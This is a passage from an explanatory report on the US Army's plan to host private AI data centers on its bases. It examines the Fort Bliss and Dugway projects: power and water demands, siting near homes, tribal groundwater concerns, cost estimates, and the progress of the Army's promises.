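Col. John Oliver took a warmer tone with Myers in June, saying that the Army differs from Meta or Google because "we're part of the communities that are there" and that it would meet residents regularly to look for solutions. The Army also points to its conditions on power and water, which address two of the most common complaints. Neither covers noise or exhaust, and generating power on site adds to both.

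Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks the approach is sound. He told Myers that communities tended to accept data centers more readily where companies had explained the costs and benefits ahead of time. People want to know about energy, water, noise and the overall cost, and what they would get in return, such as jobs or better internet service. He is more cautious about the jobs, because construction needs electricians, plumbers, welders and pipefitters, nearly all of whom are in short supply. A project may have to bring them in or take them from other local work.

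West's advice makes sense, although it's hard to separate cause and effect because companies may be more open where they already expect a welcome. Openness also won't help much if a project is loud and brings few permanent jobs.

The Army's bidding process makes Myers's advice hard to follow. While bids are open, officials can't discuss rival plans, and residents don't know what a company would build. At Fort Bliss, the Army chose Carlyle about a month before it held the listening session that Myers describes. For the nine bases, the Army could release some information before January 18 without revealing anything about a bidder, including the parcel maps, the noise limits and the amount of water each area can spare. It could also promise to publish a draft of every environmental study for comment, which the new rules probably don't require.

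### Does base land avoid the fight?

Spotlight PA reports that a data center project facing local opposition has roughly a 50 percent chance of cancellation. It also quotes a critic who says that Trump's faster federal permitting has achieved little because most permits are local. Nieberg cites a Data Center Watch tally of nearly $64 billion in projects that companies had delayed or canceled after local opposition. These figures help explain why a developer would value a site with no zoning vote, although they don't prove that opposition caused every delay or cancellation, since weak projects attract opposition too.

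Moving a project to a base removes the step where opponents are strongest. Opponents then turn to state permit hearings, utility commissions, courts and Congress, which are slower and more expensive for residents and usually require lawyers and experts. The Army's offer therefore gives developers an advantage, partly by making it harder for neighbors to stop a project. That can make neighbors angrier, as in Fairbanks, and they can act on that anger in many elections over a lease of 25 years or more.

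How much dispute a developer avoids will depend on the project's design. A campus with dry cooling, a modest gas plant and an existing pipeline needs very little from its neighbors, while one that relies on city wastewater and a new transmission line needs their cooperation for years. Of the nine bases, Lewis-McChord looks like the hardest place to get approval for a large gas plant, because of the state license, the carbon charge and the groundwater the base shares with nearby towns. Fort Hood would probably be the easiest without Abbott's moratorium.

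## What happened at Fort Bliss and Dugway, the first two bases

More than eight months after the Army picked developers for Fort Bliss and Dugway Proving Ground, neither project appears to have a signed lease, a public environmental review or any construction. In March the Army expected the Fort Bliss data center to start operating in fiscal 2027, which ends on September 30, 2027, and the Dugway data center in fiscal 2029. The Fort Bliss project will probably be late. The Dugway project has more time, but the Army has published very little about its design.

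### Has the Army leased the land?

Reports conflict on whether the Army has leased land at Fort Bliss to Carlyle. In These Times wrote in December that it had. The magazine relied on a Military.com reporter and cited no lease, Army announcement or company filing.

The earlier evidence points the other way:

- March 26: the Army announced the selections and said "the deal is not yet final."
- April 22: Army officials said they had no definitive agreement with Carlyle, according to The Texas Tribune.
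- May 21: Escobar (2026), who represents El Paso in Congress, wrote to the Army secretary about a term sheet that the two sides had apparently not yet signed.
- August 29: KSL was still calling the Dugway data center a proposal.
- October 14: Mendoza-Moyers and Ratje (2026), in *New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans*, described the Fort Bliss project as planned, while two private data centers nearby were already under construction.

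"Leased" probably refers loosely to the March selection. The Army publicized that selection widely and would have little reason to keep quiet about a lease, though it and Carlyle could have signed one since October without announcing it. Lenders usually want a notice of the lease in the county's property records, so those are a good place to check for one.

The environmental review is also behind schedule or close to it. According to Escobar, the Army planned to start the review almost immediately after signing the term sheet and finish it before the end of 2026. Less than four weeks remain, and no draft seems to be public. Fort Bliss' *Environmental Documents* page doesn't list a data center study, but the base last updated the page on March 3, before the Army chose Carlyle.

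Even if the Army signed the term sheet in the summer, the plan left time only for an environmental assessment, the shorter kind of study. To rely on that assessment alone, the Army would have to find that a data center complex using more power than El Paso would have no significant effects. Opponents would have a good chance of persuading a judge to examine that finding closely.

### From 100 megawatts to 3 gigawatts

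Deputy Under Secretary David Fitzgerald told reporters on April 22 that the Army wanted about 100 megawatts of computing at Fort Bliss by the end of 2027 and expected the complex to need 3 gigawatts of electricity by 2029.

El Paso Electric, the local utility, has about 460,000 customers in Texas and New Mexico. The most they have ever used at once is just over 2.3 gigawatts, in the summer of 2023, and the utility has about 2.9 gigawatts of generating capacity. The Fort Bliss complex would need more power than either amount. Over a whole year, the gap between the complex's use and the customers' would be even wider, because customers come near their peak only on the hottest afternoons, while a data center runs at a nearly constant level.

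Escobar's letter gives a slightly smaller size, approaching 2.5 gigawatts. That could be the power for the computers alone rather than the whole site. At the efficiency the Army now wants, a complex drawing 3 gigawatts in total would use about 2.6 gigawatts for computing.

Both the start and the end of the schedule look unrealistic. If "by 2029" means the end of that year, Carlyle would have to add about 120 megawatts every month for two years after the first phase opened. Jeff Waksman, an assistant secretary of the Army, said the power would most likely come from combined-cycle gas turbines, which use their exhaust heat to make steam. Buyers of large turbines now wait five years or more, so Carlyle would need to have already reserved turbines for a site it may not get.

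The first 100 megawatts are less far-fetched. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got a data center of about that size running in Memphis in roughly four months, using an existing factory building and truck-mounted gas turbines. But Carlyle would start on empty desert and can't build until the Army finishes its review. Fitzgerald said in April that construction would have to begin "in the not-so-distant future".

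The two private projects near El Paso suggest how Carlyle could get around the wait for turbines. El Paso Electric plans to power Meta's data center at first with more than 800 small gas generators totaling 366 megawatts. Oracle wants to use 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells to power Project Jupiter, the campus it is building with OpenAI in Santa Teresa, New Mexico. Both choices suggest that large turbines weren't available soon enough, though possibly neither company gave that as its reason.

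### What $2 billion would buy

Bisnow, citing the Financial Times, reported that each site was expected to cost $2 billion. The Army had not released an official estimate for Fort Bliss by late April.

Meta's data center in El Paso is a useful comparison. It will eventually draw 1 gigawatt, and The Texas Tribune puts its cost at $10 billion. That is too little to include the computers, so it is probably the price of the buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. The utility is building the power plant separately. At $2,000 per kilowatt, a gas plant adds $2 billion per gigawatt:

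$10 billion + $2 billion = $12 billion per gigawatt, without computers

$2 billion ÷ $12 billion per gigawatt ≈ 0.17 gigawatts, or 170 megawatts

So $2 billion would cover the buildings and power plant for the first phase at Fort Bliss, with some left over. It wouldn't cover the first phase's computers, at about $2.5 billion. The full project is in another class:

| | Fort Bliss, 3 gigawatts | Dugway, 1 gigawatt |
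|---|---|---|
| Buildings and equipment | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Power plant | $6 billion | $2 billion |
| Computers | $65 billion | $22 billion |
| Total | About $100 billion | About $34 billion |

Project Jupiter's reported price is much higher, at $165 billion for 2.45 gigawatts, or $67 billion per gigawatt. That price may include replacing the computers several times.

The $2 billion could also be the developer's own money, with lenders providing the rest. If Carlyle borrowed 80 percent of the cost, $2 billion would support a $10 billion project, enough for about 800 megawatts, not counting the computers. More than two-thirds of the complex would still be unfunded.

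Carlyle manages $477 billion for pension funds and other investors, so it can raise large sums. But its own distributable earnings in 2025 were just under $1.7 billion, and it will need tenants before banks lend tens of billions. The Texas Tribune describes a plan in which Carlyle would use most of the capacity for its business and the military would get a more secure portion. "Its business" presumably means renting the space to technology companies, since an investment firm has no use for gigawatts of computing.

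No tenant has been announced for Fort Bliss or Dugway, which is their biggest difference from the two private projects. Both private sites are under construction, one by Meta for its own use and the other, Project Jupiter, by Oracle and OpenAI together. The older Army leases also had fewer problems when the tenant wanted the property for its own use.

### Who would supply the power

On April 22 the Army held a public listening session at Fort Bliss, where residents could question base leaders and experts, according to DVIDS (2026), the military's media service. Fitzgerald, Carlyle and both local utilities attended. Carlyle's representative didn't answer questions or give details about the data center or its power plant.

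The utilities knew little more than the residents. El Paso Electric said the Army hadn't formally requested service and was still considering where the power would come from and whether to connect to the regional grid. Waksman confirmed that the Army hadn't decided whether El Paso Electric or an independent company would build the plant.

These answers came almost a month after the Army chose Carlyle in a competition that required a plan for at least 100 megawatts of on-site power. The Army may have accepted an outline and left the details for later. By June, Col. John Oliver was telling Myers that the proposals had to avoid drawing on the local grid. El Paso Electric could still build a separate plant for the site, as it is doing for Meta.

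Army officials also said the project wouldn't affect El Pasoans' electricity or water bills. Escobar replied that the public had seen no detailed projections or enforceable commitments. Her objection is fair, because keeping that promise depends mostly on the contract with the utility, which nobody could write until the Army decided whether it wanted a grid connection.

An efficient 3-gigawatt gas plant running all year would also emit about 9.6 million metric tons of carbon dioxide, as much as 2.1 million cars. Mendoza-Moyers, whose article The Gilmer Mirror reprinted in full, compares the combined emissions of all three data centers in the area to those of more than two million cars. That looks low if the Fort Bliss complex reaches full size, so the estimate may be based on a smaller complex or plants that run less.

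Regulators have mostly considered the three projects separately, partly because they are in two states. The levels of soot and nitrogen oxides predicted in the filings for Meta and Project Jupiter are relatively low, but Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, warned that the health effects on nearby communities could be significant. People downwind will breathe the combined pollution from all three projects, so an Army review of Fort Bliss alone would not cover all of it.

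### Where the water would come from

In its January solicitation, the Army rated El Paso's water risk as "extremely high". Fort Bliss gets most of its water from its own wells, which tap the Hueco Bolson, the aquifer that is also the city's main source. El Paso Water, the city's utility, can supply the base as a backup. The utility said in April that the Army had only recently brought it into the discussion and that it had no details on how the data center could replace the water it used.

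Fitzgerald promised that the project would be "water neutral". In June, Oliver described one way to do this. Carlyle would drill a new well on the base to feed the desalination plant that the Army and El Paso Water own together, and the extra drinking water would offset what the data center used. He hoped this would leave the area with more water than before, but said the Army didn't yet know if the engineering would work.

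The idea makes sense on a small scale, because pumping brackish water for the plant can help keep that water away from the city's freshwater wells. But a new well takes more water out of the aquifer and puts none back, so the project would be "net-positive" only in fresh water.

One well also can't offset much. If the cooling relied entirely on evaporation, it would use about 9,600 gallons a day for each megawatt of computing:

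First phase: 100 megawatts × 9,600 gallons ≈ 1 million gallons a day

Full size: 2,600 megawatts × 9,600 gallons ≈ 25 million gallons a day

A good well might produce one or two million gallons a day, enough for the first phase. At full size, the data center would evaporate nearly as much water as the desalination plant was designed to produce, about 27.5 million gallons a day. The steam turbines in a 3-gigawatt gas plant could evaporate another 14 million.

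Carlyle would therefore need dry cooling for most of the complex, and probably for the power plant too. Particle News' *Army Picks Carlyle and CyrusOne for Hyperscale Data Centers* mentions a closed water system, which may be a step toward dry cooling but could still evaporate water outdoors. The most useful figure the Army could publish is the number of gallons Carlyle may evaporate each year at full size.

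### The site beside the fence

The site is in far east El Paso, near Loop 375 and Montana Avenue. Homes, El Paso Electric's Montana power station, and the Camp East Montana immigrant detention center are nearby.

In her May 21 letter to Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, Escobar objected mainly to this location. Army representatives had said that sites deeper inside the base could interfere with training and weapons testing. Escobar found it hard to believe that a base larger than Rhode Island had no other suitable site.

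The site takes up only about 0.1 percent of Fort Bliss, but much of the rest is ranges where troops fire tank guns and missiles. A site farther inside the base would also need longer gas pipes, power lines and roads. Fitzgerald said the Army chose Fort Bliss partly because El Paso already had water and electricity infrastructure, and most of that is near the fence.

Escobar also doubted that Carlyle could protect the neighbors by setting the buildings back within the site. The numbers support her. If the 1,384 acres formed a square, each side would be about 7,800 feet long. Leaving half a mile empty along one side would take up a third of the land:

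2,640 feet ÷ 7,800 feet ≈ 34%

At the planned density, the remaining land would hold about 2 gigawatts. To fit both a wide buffer and a 3-gigawatt complex, Carlyle would have to build upward or put the power plant somewhere else.

The letter also raises a security problem. Army representatives told Escobar that they hadn't finished the anti-terrorism assessments, even though Maj. Gen. Curtis Taylor, who commands Fort Bliss, had argued that the military needs to protect its servers and that a base is a good place to do it. A data center beside the outer fence gets less protection from the base than one in the middle, so the Army should have compared the sites' security before choosing one.

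Escobar asked for a classified briefing, more public information and a slower process, and urged the Army and Carlyle to reconsider the site. The Army doesn't seem to have replied publicly. It may have answered privately, and a classified briefing would leave little public record.

In These Times describes Montana Vista, a community east of the city, as "initially identified" for the project, which hints that the site has changed. Neither the Army nor Carlyle appears to have announced a move, and the phrase may just be a rough description of the original site. Comparing the January parcel map with the map in the eventual lease would show whether the site moved.

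Ralph Carrasco, a Montana Vista resident who opposes the project, told the magazine that civilians would get "the bulk of the damage, with no compensation for it". Any compensation would depend partly on whether local governments can tax the buildings. The Texas Tribune reports that they probably could, though that might change if the Army ended up owning the buildings. El Paso might not have collected full taxes on a private site either, since local governments gave Meta and Project Jupiter tax incentives.

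Particle News reports that about 2,000 jobs are expected in El Paso. Most would probably be in construction, because very large data centers need only a few hundred permanent workers per gigawatt, and often fewer.

Other critics object to what the military would do with the computers. Roberto González, who studies US militarism at San José State University, told Truthout that he worried about AI speeding up killing and expanding surveillance. Moving the site or saving water wouldn't address that objection.

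Fitzgerald said in April that he was looking for "common ground" with the city's leaders. He also called the data center a strategic priority for the whole department and said "we need to put them somewhere". Residents could reasonably conclude that they had a say in how, and perhaps where, the Army built the data center, but not in whether the Army would build it.

### Dugway is remote but still has neighbors

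Dugway, a remote weapons testing range in the Utah desert, looks like a much easier place for a data center than Fort Bliss. The Army has until fiscal 2029 to get the data center running, two years longer than it has at Fort Bliss. The developer, CyrusOne, already builds and runs data centers and is owned by investment funds managed by KKR and BlackRock.

A remote site reduces problems with noise and exhaust more than problems with water. The Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, a tribe of 134 enrolled members, has a reservation of about 28 square miles just northeast of the proving ground. Its leaders announced their opposition in August. They say that groundwater is the tribe's only source of water, that Tooele County has already promised more groundwater than it has, and that the data center could contaminate what remains.

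The tribe expects the data center to use 500 megawatts and discharge up to 250,000 gallons of salty wastewater a day. Particle News puts it at about 1 gigawatt. The smaller figure may cover only a first phase, or one of the two may be out of date. The Army hadn't described Dugway's technology and didn't immediately answer KSL's questions.

The wastewater figure gives a rough idea of the total water use. If operators drain one gallon for every four that evaporate:

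250,000 gallons × 4 = 1 million gallons evaporated a day

A million gallons a day would be about a quarter of what cooling 500 megawatts by evaporation alone would take, which suggests a mostly dry system that uses water on hot days. It is still enough for more than 3,000 homes. For a tribe of 134 people with no other water source, the effect on its wells matters far more than the county's total supply.

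An Army fact sheet says the power and water systems will "minimize strain on public utilities". That offers the tribe little, because its wells are private. Someone would have to measure the groundwater before construction, model how far the data center's pumping would lower it, and monitor the tribe's wells afterward.

Tribal leaders wrote to Governor Spencer Cox and got no response. They have also asked Tooele County to oppose any zoning requests, but the county generally can't zone a federal base. According to the fact sheet, the Army will do an environmental review before work begins. That review is probably the tribe's best chance to get limits on pumping.

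Dugway has commercial drawbacks too. Workers would have to travel a long way or live on site, and a gigawatt plant would need a large gas supply. CyrusOne would also find it harder to sell surplus electricity because there are few customers nearby. Although Dugway doesn't have Fort Bliss's problem of too many neighbors, the Army may have trouble finding a tenant willing to go there.

### Promises so far

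No deadline for the projects themselves has passed, so it's too early to say the Army has broken its main promises, though some are at risk.

| What the Army promised or planned | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choose developers by competition | Met in March |
| Meet with El Paso residents | Met in April, but with few details to discuss |
| Finish the Fort Bliss environmental review by the end of 2026 | Likely to be missed; no public draft found |
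| Start operating at Fort Bliss in fiscal 2027 | Likely to be missed |
| Reach 3 gigawatts at Fort Bliss by 2029 | Very unlikely |
| Start operating at Dugway in fiscal 2029 | Possible if the lease and review are finished in 2027 |
| Use no more water than the project replaces | Not tested; no settled method |
| Leave local electricity and water bills alone | Not tested; no published contracts |
| Build with no upfront cost to taxpayers | Not tested; no construction |

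### What the Army changed in November

The Army hasn't said that it wrote the November terms in response to Fort Bliss or Dugway, but their timing and content suggest that it wrote at least two of them for that reason.

The clearest change is in how the Army handles water. At Fort Bliss, officials promised water neutrality and then looked for a way to achieve it. In November, the Army set its rules for cooling water at the start. Under those rules, Carlyle could cool its computers with brackish groundwater, but it couldn't use drinking water and offset that by supplying the desalination plant.

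The Army's experience at Fort Bliss likely also influenced its power requirements. In April it was still deciding who would build the plant there, but in November it required every bidder to propose a power plant. Events in El Paso probably aren't the whole explanation, since the Army had sought power plants without data centers in June and wants backup electricity for its own reasons.

The change from a 50-year lease to the 25-year one Cook reports is harder to connect to the dispute, because nobody in El Paso seems to have made the lease's length a main complaint.

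The published accounts of the November terms include no minimum distance from homes, which was Escobar's biggest concern, and no requirement to get figures from local utilities before the Army picks a winner. The Army could therefore repeat the El Paso dispute at Fort Hood or Fort Bragg, where some of the land it offered in January was within half a mile of homes.

The new terms don't automatically apply to Carlyle or CyrusOne, because neither Fort Bliss nor Dugway is among the nine bases. The Army could still ask for similar conditions in its negotiations with them, which have already lasted more than eight months. If talks take as long in the next round, a developer chosen in April 2027 would still have no lease that December.
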